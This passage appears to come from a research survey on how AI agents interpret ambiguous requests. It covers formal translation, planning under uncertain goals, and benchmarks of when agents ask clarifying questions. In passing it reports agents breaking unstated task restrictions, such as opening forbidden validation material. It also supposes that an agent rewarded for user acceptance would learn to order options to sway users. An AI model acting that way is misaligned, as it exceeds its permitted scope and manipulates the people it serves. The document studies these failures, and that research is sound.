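AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding*, a reference page for developers, attributes the ambiguity report to text with "multiple valid logical interpretations", but the report can also have other causes. For example, the policy model might define a variable for months of service only as "how long the employee has worked". According to AWS, a model translating "2 years" may then fail to convert it to 24 months, and the translations may differ even though the employee's question was clear. An and colleagues found that revising the chatbot's answer fixed only 24.6% of answers reported as ambiguous, compared with 68.8% of those that lacked a condition. They recommend revising the policy model instead, because it often lacked a variable or had two that overlapped in meaning.

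Disagreement is better evidence of ambiguity when it persists after such problems are fixed. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement between formulas as a sign that a requirement has several plausible readings. A solver then finds a case where the formulas differ, which helps people reword the requirement.

One of Dai and colleagues' tasks asks whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word ("bca" is a rotation of "abc"), but doesn't specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. Of 22 valid formulas in ordinary logic, 13 gave "true" in that case and matched the benchmark's reference, while two others agreed with each other on "false". In one of the two new languages, eight of ten formulas gave "false", while in the other all ten gave "true". A system using either language alone would have found strong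 agreement and missed the ambiguity that comparing the two reveals. Dai and colleagues found this case by hand, so it doesn't show how often the method would detect ambiguity.

The list task also produced two recurring formulas, but its wording was clear. We can tell an ambiguous request from a mistranslated one by looking at an input on which the formulas differ. Someone could reasonably want either answer for an empty word, but nobody who asked for the largest index would want −1 for [6,0,1,2,3]. A person, or a model that doesn't share the translators' mistake, has to make that judgement, but only for requests on which the translations disagree.

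### Readings that every model misses

Agreement reflects only the readings that the translators produce. In the old-files example, there was a 30% chance that the user meant files untouched for years. If all three models translate "old" as "superseded", the agreement score is 1.0, but the probability that they are right is still 0.7. Requiring agreement also wouldn't have caught the file-copying mistake that all six of Councilman and colleagues' models made.

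Translations can also agree because the target language can't express one of the possible readings. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether it is fake, the models can all agree on a translation that makes the claim valid. The service will probably list the phrase as untranslated, and AWS advises companies to treat that as a warning.

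Contrapuntal languages have a similar limit because their words come from the model's first ten formulas. Dai and colleagues analysed 216 failures and found that 38.9% were wrong acceptances. In most of those, none of the initial formulas was right.

As with the translators into temporal logic, users' verdicts could still show how much confidence agreement justifies. If users accepted 700 of 1,000 results on which the models agreed unanimously, unanimous agreement would justify about 70% confidence for similar requests, although we couldn't tell from the score which of those requests had a reading the models missed.

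## Planning when the goal itself is uncertain

The systems described so far settle on one reading of a request before they act, and ask or abstain if they can't. An agent can also plan without choosing one reading. It keeps a list of possible goals with a probability for each, called a belief, and looks for a plan that does well across the list. The archive plan for the "old files" in the first section worked this way.

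### Four ways to satisfy a belief

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) shows how to plan with uncertain goals written in temporal logic. The robot learned its task from human demonstrations, which usually fit several formulas. If everyone the robot watched put the plates down before the cutlery, that order could be a rule or a coincidence.

A plan either satisfies a single formula or it doesn't, but satisfying a belief could mean several things. Shah and colleagues propose four criteria:

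- Most likely: satisfy the formula with the highest probability and ignore the rest.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: satisfy the formulas with the highest total probability.
- Chance constrained: choose an acceptable risk, keep the most likely formulas until their probabilities add up to at least one minus that risk, and apply minimum regret to those.

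Suppose a robot has to put plates, cutlery and glasses on a table. It gives a probability of 0.5 to the rule that plates come before cutlery, 0.3 to the rule that glasses come last, and 0.2 to the rule that glasses come first. There are six possible orders:

| Order | Rules satisfied | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plates, cutlery, glasses | Plates before cutlery, glasses last | 0.8 |
| Glasses, plates, cutlery | Plates before cutlery, glasses first | 0.7 |
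| Plates, glasses, cutlery | Plates before cutlery | 0.5 |
| Cutlery, plates, glasses | Glasses last | 0.3 |
| Glasses, cutlery, plates | Glasses first | 0.2 |
| Cutlery, glasses, plates | None | 0 |

Under the most-likely criterion, the robot may choose any of the first three orders, including the third, which has only a 50% chance of being right. Under maximum coverage, it may choose either of the first two, since each satisfies two rules. Under minimum regret, it must choose the first. With a 25% risk allowance, the chance-constrained robot needs rules whose probabilities total at least 0.75. The first rule has a probability of only 0.5, so the robot also keeps the second, which brings the total to 0.8. It has to satisfy both rules, so it also chooses the first order.

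The last two criteria differ when the least likely rule is easy to meet. If the 20% rule required putting out napkins, a minimum-regret robot would put them out and reach a total of 1.0, while the chance-constrained robot would have no reason to do so.

Maximum coverage can go badly wrong. In one of the paper's examples, two formulas with probabilities of 5% and 15% are compatible with each other but not with a third, which has a probability of 80%. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two and ignores the third. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage for formulas that come from different experts, and minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations. A vague request is more like the second case, because the formulas are guesses about what one person wants. The minimum-regret total is then the confidence figure from the first section, before allowing for execution errors.

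### Setting a real table

Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on a robot arm that set a table with eight pieces. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl formed a stack, so they had to be placed in that order, which left 6,720 valid orders for all eight pieces. An earlier program had used 30 demonstrations to assign probabilities to 25 formulas, and the true formula was only the fourth most likely.

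The program plans for all the formulas at once by turning each into a small machine that tracks what remains to be done, and running the machines side by side. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, although in practice many combinations are impossible. Here, combining the machines' states with the 256 possible states of the table gave 774,400 states. The robot learned by trial and error in a simulation where each placement worked 80% of the time.

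| Criterion | Formulas kept | Robot successes (of 20) | Simulated failures (of 20,000) | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 12 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, 30% risk | 3 | 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, 10% risk | 4 | 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 20 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, and the robot that followed it broke that rule about half the time. Keeping two more formulas cut failures to less than 0.1%. The true formula was still not among the three, so together they must have imposed the missing rule. A plan can therefore succeed even though the planner has dropped the right reading, if satisfying the readings it kept happens to satisfy the right one too.

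The safer robots also used fewer of the valid orders. This hardly matters when setting a dinner table, but it would in a task where people value variety. All 20,000 runs used one belief about one task, so they don't show how often such beliefs lead to the right behaviour elsewhere.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

PUnS starts from a belief about the goal that another program has supplied. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how to derive such a belief from a written reward function, a rule that scores whatever the robot does. The robot treats this function as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind, rather than as the definition of success, as a robot normally would.

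In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects grass and dirt but doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes her instructions literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

The inference assumes that designers tend to write goals that would work well where they expect the robot to operate:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated goal produces there)

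The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β stands for how good the designer is at writing goals. Suppose β is 1 and Alice could write either "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". If grass is bad, the first instruction leads to behaviour worth 8 points to her and the second to behaviour worth 5, so she writes "avoid grass" with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁵) = 95%. If grass is harmless, "avoid grass" is worth 7 because of the detours and "ignore grass" is worth 8, so she writes "avoid grass" with probability 27%. A robot that started with even odds and read "avoid grass" would then believe that grass is bad with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27) = 78%.

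Her instruction gives no evidence about whether lava is harmful, harmless or valuable. The places she had in mind had no lava, so her words would have worked equally well there in all three cases. Each possibility therefore keeps the probability it started with.

Keeping this uncertainty doesn't help a robot that maximises its average score. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, its average value is 0, so a short cut across it that saves 4 points still looks 4 points better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible true goals and choose the path whose worst score across the sample is highest. Compared with the longer path, the short cut's worst score is −10 + 4 = −6, so the robot goes round.

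In the version that worked best, the robot considers the worst case across its sampled goals separately at each step, so one sampled goal that penalises lava is enough to make it avoid lava. When it judges whole paths instead, a single sampled goal has to capture the worst case for every terrain at once.

The researchers tested this on small grid maps. The designer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the goal literally. It also did better when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, although the two sensors had always agreed on the designer's maps. In a harder test, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still mostly avoided lava if the designer's goal was a direct function of those measurements. All the methods did much worse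 when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it labelled some lava squares as targets. The designers in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show whether people write goals the way the model assumes.

The same idea applies to requests. Suppose someone says "clear out the old files" while thinking of her own drafts, and a colleague's dataset is in the same folder. She has told the agent nothing about the dataset. An agent that reasoned like the cautious robot would leave it alone, but to do that it would have to know which files she meant, and people rarely say.

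### How "a few" becomes a set of probabilities

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret words. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Lassiter and Goodman apply this reasoning to vague adjectives such as "tall". In their model, a listener treats the cutoff for "tall" as unknown and considers which cutoffs and heights would have made the word a sensible choice.

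"A few" works the same way with an upper cutoff. Suppose a user wants two, three, four or five blocks moved, with each number equally likely at first, and the largest number that counts as "a few" is also equally likely to be any of these. The user says either "move a few blocks" or "move some blocks", where "some" fits every number.

1. Take one cutoff, say three. A literal listener who hears "a few" would give two and three a probability of 1/2 each. After "some", every number would have 1/4.
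2. Assume that the speaker chooses words in proportion to the probability they give the right number. A speaker who wants three blocks then says "a few" with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.
3. Repeat this for every number and cutoff, multiply by the starting probabilities, and rescale so that the results add up to 1.

| | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants this many | 43% | 30% | 18% | 9% |
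| This many counts as "a few" | 100% | 86% | 64% | 34% |

The word is vague because the second row has no sharp boundary. The first row is a belief, which a robot can use to plan. If the user will forgive an error of one block, moving two blocks satisfies her 73% of the time and moving three satisfies her 91%. Moving three is therefore the better plan, although two is the most likely meaning.

The result depends on the starting probabilities, so "a few" boxes in a warehouse would need another calculation. It also depends on the theory. Qing and Franke (2014) present a similar-looking model based on a different idea, that the cutoffs of such words follow from what makes language work best in a given context. A robot's designers would have to check either model against what people accept.

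### A bound on how much the plan could lose

A belief also allows a statement about how bad a plan could be. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for robots that learn from demonstrations:

1. Draw a large sample of possible goals, each as often as the belief says it should occur.
2. For each goal, calculate the plan's loss, which is how much worse the plan does than the best possible plan for that goal.
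3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest and read off a high position in the list.

With N samples, a bound that should hold for a share α of the belief is the loss at position

k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The middle term is a safety margin for the luck of the sample. With 100 samples and α = 0.9, k = 90 + 1.645 × 3 − 0.5 = 94.4, which rounds up to 95.

Suppose an agent samples 100 meanings of "clear out the old files" and measures the archive plan's loss in minutes of the user's time. The loss is one minute in 80 samples, five minutes in 15, and an hour in the other five because a colleague can't find a shared file. The 95th smallest loss is five minutes, so the agent can be 95% confident that the plan's loss is at most five minutes under at least 90% of its belief. If the loss had been an hour in six samples rather than in five, the bound would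 have been an hour.

Like KnowNo's 99%, the 95% accounts only for random variation in the sample, not for the chance that the belief itself is wrong. The formula also assumes independent samples, but the usual sampling method produces each goal by slightly changing the last one, so the true margin should be somewhat wider.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grid maps where the robot had to learn how strongly to avoid each terrain. With α = 0.95, the true loss stayed within the bound on 98% of the maps. An earlier bound never failed, but it was more than 100 times looser and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match what the new one achieved with one.

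They also used it to compare three ways of driving after one demonstration of safe driving. It ranked them correctly, with a bound of 0.85 for a driver that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A simpler bound, based on the worst conceivable goal, ranked the safe driver last because that driver preferred the right-hand lane, unlike the demonstrator, and the bound gave as much weight to a difference in lanes as to a difference in collisions.

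A robot can also use the bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. Brown and Niekum suggest that a hospital robot learning to lift patients could request more demonstrations until its bound is low enough. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops bounds of this kind into a test of whether the robot has seen enough.

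### Language models as the source of the belief

None of these methods could process an ordinary request. Recent systems use a language model to propose the possible goals. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) turns an ambiguous sentence into several formulas with plausibility scores, which it can rescale into probabilities. It can also show the user a path for each formula. In its example, one reading lets the robot pass through area A on its way to B and the other forbids it, a difference that is much easier to see on a map than in a formula.

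*GIST-CMTF* (2026) does something similar for office agents. "Take care of this email" could mean summarize it, draft a reply, send a reply or archive it. The system may treat the request as ambiguous if several goals have similar confidence, if a detail is missing, or if acting on the top goal would send, delete or share something. The last condition accounts for how bad a mistake would be, as Derner's table of penalties does.

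In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), the model writes one plausible interpretation of the request at a time, then proposes next actions for each. This separates doubt about the goal from doubt about how to reach it, the two factors in the first section's sum. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes an agent that decides whether to ask again or commit based on how likely it considers each candidate goal.

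The weak point of this kind of planning is the agent's probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared language models with exact calculation on two tasks, one of them based on the game of twenty questions. Given the same evidence, the models, which answered without extended reasoning, diverged from the correct beliefs after only a few steps. An ideal reasoner eventually gave the right answer, on average, over 30 percentage points more probability than any of the models did. Neither task involved interpreting requests, but an agent that updates its beliefs after each of the user's replies has to do the same kind of calculation.

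A language model can leave the arithmetic to the rest of the system. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot works with a person whose target it doesn't know. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares that with what the person did. The system turns these comparisons into a belief about the target and passes it to a planner. The comparisons can be wrong, but researchers can test them one by one, which is easier than checking a single figure that a model gives for the whole question.

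### When the list or the probabilities are wrong

Rescaled scores always add up to 1, so if a translator gives two formulas scores of 6 and 2, they become 75% and 25% even if the user meant neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method can't be expected to work unless the true goal, or something close to it, is among the candidates. For example, if their robot had stored terrain as colour values, probably no candidate would have described the true goal well.

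The belief also depends on how reliable the robot assumes its evidence is. When Brown and Niekum's demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, the bound was highly accurate if the robot allowed for mistakes, but often lower than the true loss if it assumed the demonstrator was nearly perfect. A system that treats a hasty request as a careful one could underestimate its loss in the same way.

We can at least measure how often the list omits the user's goal. If it included past users' goals 95% of the time, a bound that covers 90% of the belief covers at least 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases, provided that new requests resemble the old ones and the probabilities within the list are right. The table-setting results are also mildly encouraging, because three wrong formulas produced the right behaviour. They did so because any behaviour that satisfied all three also satisfied the true rules. Satisfying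 the listed goals wouldn't help a user whose unlisted goal conflicts with them.

### Too cautious to be useful

A planner that tries to avoid bad outcomes under every possible goal may do very little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would go around a giant pot of gold as well as lava. With enough candidate goals, almost any change to a folder would be disastrous under at least one of them.

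How bad this gets depends partly on what the planner compares its plan with. The −6 for the short cut was relative to the longer path. If the robot compares every plan with staying where it is, it will tend to stay put when it is very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing plans with typical behaviour on the designer's maps, but they expect the best comparison to vary with the situation.

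Brown and Niekum's measure penalizes doing nothing, because it compares each plan with the best one for the same goal. An agent that leaves the folder untouched has a loss under every goal that involves tidying it. Their bound also ignores the most extreme part of the belief, so one far-fetched goal can't rule out a plan. This gives the user less protection. In the folder example, the five samples with a loss of an hour had no effect on the bound. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it is better for the robot to ask the designer about the goals it can't tell apart.

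### Users who don't yet know what they want

All these methods assume that there is a true goal to be uncertain about. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the lava paper, states the assumption that the designer knows the true reward function "implicitly". Holter and colleagues argue that people settle what a word means to them by seeing it applied. There is evidence for their argument, which casts doubt on the assumption.

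*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied people who graded a language model's outputs. Although they needed criteria to grade the outputs, they had to do some grading before they knew what their criteria were, and the criteria changed as they went. The paper calls this "criteria drift". *iRULER* (2026) found that people who applied their own scoring rules to pieces of writing noticed flaws in the rules and sharpened them.

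Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were to imagine buying. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before they could state a preference. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The researchers then built simulated shoppers who start out aware of only some of their preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start. When it instead talked with a shopper for up to five turns and the shopper then chose from its recommendations, the shopper got the right product 27.6% of the time.

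A clarifying question is of little use to someone who has no answer yet. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants an essay with a "unique" tone but can't say what that tone is, and finds out by rejecting drafts that are too intimate or too distant. They trained two small language models to offer options while the user is unsure and to refine the work once the user knows more. In simulated conversations, the models uncovered about 10% more of what the user wanted than the best alternatives did, and the conversations were about a third shorter. In a study with 75 people, users were more satisfied and finished sooner.

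This answers part of the objection. If people have a preference they can't yet put into words, a belief over goals still makes sense, and the agent should update it from their reactions to examples as well as their answers. The simulated users in both papers are like this. In Saracay and colleagues' paper, each shopper has one right product from the start, and both teams assume that people never drop a preference once they find it. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some users may instead form their intent during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

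In that case, the probability that a plan will satisfy the user depends on what the agent shows her. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people whose criteria drift have learned something about their own standards or are just reacting to the outputs in front of them. A company could test this for its own agent by varying the order of the options. If 80% of users accept the archive plan when it comes first but only 60% when it comes second, acceptance depends partly on the order, and an agent rewarded for acceptance would learn to show that plan first.

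## How people word long tasks, and whether agents notice what is missing

How much people leave out of a request depends partly on who they think will carry it out. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers to describe a months-long project twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI system. The descriptions for AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175-word average for colleagues.

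The descriptions for colleagues gave a goal and left the route open, so the researchers compare them to a compass. The descriptions for AI were more prescriptive, like railway tracks. All 16 people spelled out what the AI should produce, half told it which sources to use, and one designer wanted a report every day. The participants trusted a colleague to work out what they hadn't said, but expected AI to pick one interpretation and go ahead with it. One feared that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would pick a simpler one.

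The participants all came from the researchers' own institution and had long experience with AI tools, so other people may delegate differently. They had 20 minutes for each description, and writing both in one session may have exaggerated the contrast. Nobody ran the descriptions, so the study doesn't show whether detailed tracks lead to better results. The participants did believe, though, that an agent won't notice a gap in its instructions. Several benchmarks test that belief by creating gaps on purpose.

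### Removing a detail and watching what happens

*LHAW* starts from long tasks with complete instructions and removes information in four steps:

1. A language model marks pieces of the request that someone could leave out, such as a file name or a cutoff. It rates how much each one matters and how easily an agent could guess it.
2. It rewrites the request without one or two of these pieces, favouring those that matter and are hard to guess.
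3. Agents attempt the shortened request several times. The omission is "outcome-critical" if they always fail, "divergent" if they sometimes succeed and the results vary, and "benign" if they always succeed.
4. The researchers discard the request if it has become a complete task of a different kind.

The trials are needed because it is hard to tell by reading a request whether an omission matters. In one example, the original request includes an instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The shortened version drops that instruction but keeps the requirement for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column, which is a strong hint that the calculation is needed.

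The researchers then gave the agents a tool for asking the user questions. A language model played the user. It had the original request, answered questions about the missing pieces, and told the agent to use its own judgement on anything else. These are the results for tasks that need many software tools (MCP-Atlas) and for repairs to large programs (SWE-Bench Pro). Success means at least one of three attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

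| | Full request | Detail missing | Detail missing, agent can ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
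| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

(Another table in the paper implies 77% rather than 72% for Gemini 3 Pro on MCP-Atlas.) On a third set of tasks, which simulate office work, asking added only 4 to 7 percentage points.

The size of the drop is weak evidence of how often omissions matter in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the mix and made half the omissions on MCP-Atlas outcome-critical. The effect of asking is more informative. On the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas requests, the models succeeded 8% to 14% of the time without the tool for asking questions and 52% to 76% with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, three of the four models hardly used the tool and gained little or nothing.

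Whether an omission matters also depends on the agent. On the outcome-critical SWE-Bench Pro requests, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking, but Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 45% of them.

GPT-5.2 gained the most on SWE-Bench Pro, but it didn't ask selectively on MCP-Atlas. It asked in 97% of all runs, and only 20% of the omissions were benign, so it must have asked in at least 85% of the benign ones. In the first section's terms, its questions had little discrimination. They also didn't help with the benign omissions, where its success rate was 95% without the tool and 85% with it, a difference of two tasks out of 20.

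### Agents without a user to answer

Huang and colleagues cover more kinds of gap. They wrote a full version and six underspecified versions of each of 48 tasks. In the underspecified versions, the goal, the context or the restrictions were either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full version asks for the number of lines in a file, the ambiguous-goal version asks for "a suitable summary" of it, and the missing-goal version names the file without asking for anything in particular. Five models each ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

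Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have been worth, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked something and replaced its result with the average for the same task, model and harness under full instructions. Success here means that the agent finished the task and respected every restriction in the full version:

| | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
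|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Some of these low scores don't reflect bad judgement. An agent that receives a file name and no task should stop and ask, but doing so counts as a failure in the second column. The estimates in the third column correct for this but err in the agent's favour, because they assume that any question brings out everything that was missing and ignore rules the agent broke before it asked.

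The estimates are still far below 76.5% because the agents seldom asked. In three of the harnesses, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of underspecified runs on average. In the fourth, NullClaw, the same models asked in 26.6%. These rates are much lower than most of those on MCP-Atlas, where the agents had a tool for asking questions and a user who replied. How often an agent asks therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

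The agents also asked least where a mistake was easiest to overlook. An agent without a goal is stuck, but one without restrictions can finish the job and has no sign that anything is wrong. Answers can only help in runs where the agent asked a question, so the estimated gain from answers can't exceed the share of those runs. When the goal was missing, the estimated gain was 24 points, so agents asked in at least 24% of runs. When the restrictions were missing, answers would have raised the share of runs that respected them to only 9.4%. Agents with full instructions respected the restrictions 98.7% of the time, so agents missing the restrictions can have asked in no more than about 10% of runs.

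The wording could lead agents to break the unstated rules. In a scheduling task, the version without restrictions invited the agent to use any validation material that looked useful, but opening that material counted as a violation.

Success rates on complete requests poorly predicted success rates on underspecified ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete requests but the lowest across the six underspecified versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest rate on the underspecified versions, at 24.8%. A company that picks an agent by its score on well-worded tasks could therefore choose one of the worst for the requests its staff actually write.

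### Which questions are worth asking

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help an agent that repairs software from bug reports. They removed different kinds of information from 500 real reports and ran one coding agent on a sample of 700 shortened versions. The agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs when given the full reports and 23.7% when given the shortened ones.

They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, contributed most, followed by hints about how to make the repair. A description of the correct behaviour contributed less. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

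A question about something important is still useless if the user can't answer it. A user can paste an error message or give their Python version, but probably doesn't know what order the program's internal components run in. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or do, and to be limited to one precise thing.

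The team trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that were relevant and answerable, without repeating what the report already said or falling back on stock phrases. On 250 shortened reports, a separate agent did the repairs after a simulated user had replied:

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Questions the user could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
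| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5, leading by three bugs, and asked 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about details of the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For one report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI asked no questions.

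Both models still asked mostly unanswerable questions, and it isn't clear how much answerability contributed to the result. When the researchers left it out of the training, the share of bugs fixed fell to 24.4%, barely better than without questions. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain the drop in bugs fixed. Leaving out relevance reduced the share of bugs fixed to 32.0%.

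Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, measure how quickly an agent gets the missing details. They made 2,250 underspecified versions of 750 programming problems and wrote a script with the user's answers for each. They then recorded the share of missing details that each of eleven coding agents recovered, and the turn of the conversation in which it recovered them. A combined score gives full credit for a detail recovered in the first turn, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. These are five of the eleven:

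| Agent | Missing details recovered | Average turn | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 95% | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.4 | 0.37 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 40% | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 39% | 1.6 | 0.28 |

The average turn is misleading by itself because it covers only the details the agent recovered. Aider looks almost as quick as GPT-5-Coder on this measure, but it missed 60% of the details.

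GPT-5-Coder did well partly because it put several questions into one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about one thing, wait, and only then notice the next. Li and colleagues' benchmark counts turns, so it rewards combining questions. In *LHAW*, however, a language model reviewed the agents' questions for flaws, and the most common flaw it found was asking several things at once. For a long task, combining questions is probably better if each one is easy to answer, because the user has to stop work only once.

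### When a question pays

An agent should ask when the expected gain in success, valued in the task's own terms, is greater than the cost of interrupting:

(P(success if it asks) − P(success if it goes ahead)) × V > c

V is how much better success is than failure, and c is the loss from interrupting the user, including the time they need to return to other work and any delay while the agent waits. Both must be in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. *LHAW* gives this rule in words but leaves it to future work to quantify the losses. Neither KnowNo nor TiCoder weighs V against c when deciding whether to ask.

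Suppose an agent is preparing a payroll and the request doesn't say how the company pays overtime. The agent is 70% sure that the rate is one and a half times normal pay, and it gets the rest of the work right 90% of the time. If it goes ahead, it succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If it asks someone who knows the rate, the figure is 0.90. Correcting a wrong payroll takes two hours, and an interruption costs ten minutes:

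(0.90 − 0.63) × 120 = 32 minutes

Asking the question should save three times as much time as it takes. The gain also depends on whether the user can answer. If there were only a 30% chance that the user knew the rate, the expected gain would be 0.3 × 32 ≈ 9.7 minutes, and the agent should go ahead without asking or find someone else to ask.

The request also leaves out what shade of blue the header row should be. The agent has a 50% chance of guessing right, and changing the colour takes the user two minutes:

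(1.0 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 minute

The agent is less sure of the colour than of the overtime rate, but it should ask only about the overtime rate. If it asked whenever its confidence fell below some fixed level, say 60%, it would interrupt the user about the colour and guess the overtime rate. But once it has decided to ask about overtime, a question about the colour in the same message might take the user only half a minute to answer, in which case it is worth asking too.

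An experiment in *LHAW* gives a rough idea of how much an agent's questions help. The researchers varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user and measured the average share of each MCP-Atlas task it completed. When told the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions in 300 runs and completed 16.7 percentage points more than without a tool for asking questions. That gain is equivalent to 50 whole tasks, or one for every 2.5 questions. When told nothing about the user, it asked 62 more questions and gained another 6.6 points, or one task for every three extra questions. When told the user was waiting to help, it asked a further 80 questions and gained only 2.3 more points, or one task for every twelve extra questions. Those last 80 questions would be worthwhile only if finishing a task mattered more than avoiding about twelve interruptions. The differences are small enough that chance may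 have affected them, but the pattern is what we would expect if an agent asks its most useful questions first.

To apply the rule, the agent needs a good estimate of its chance of success if it goes ahead. The next section looks at how well agents make that estimate. Asking early also helps. Someone who leaves an agent to work overnight can easily answer a question at six in the evening, but if the agent waits until midnight to ask, a whole night's work may be lost. The people in Petridis and colleagues' study wanted an agent that would question the request before starting.

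### Users who always know the answer

All the measured gains from asking questions come from simulated users who had the missing detail. If real users could answer only half of Opus 4.5's questions on MCP-Atlas, its gain would probably shrink from 31 points to about 15. Real users may also know things that no simulated user does. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that using the full bug report to judge which questions people could answer may underestimate what they know as well as overestimate it.

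The gaps are artificial too. In most of these tests, a language model made them by deleting something from a complete request or making it vague. Li and colleagues had two experts rate how natural 50 of their requests sounded. The average was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for real questions from a programmers' forum. So the wording is plausible, but the ratings don't show whether people leave out the same things the model did.

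Success also depends on whether a detail is deleted or replaced with a vague phrase. In a trial on the office tasks in *LHAW*, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 19% of the time when details were replaced with vague phrases and 30% when they were deleted. "Make sure all cell values are in their cells" is obviously missing something, while "centered in their cells" sounds complete even though it no longer specifies the direction. Huang and colleagues, however, found that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information. This is probably because their ambiguous versions still contained part of what the agent needed, whereas in *LHAW* the vague phrase and the deletion remove the same detail.

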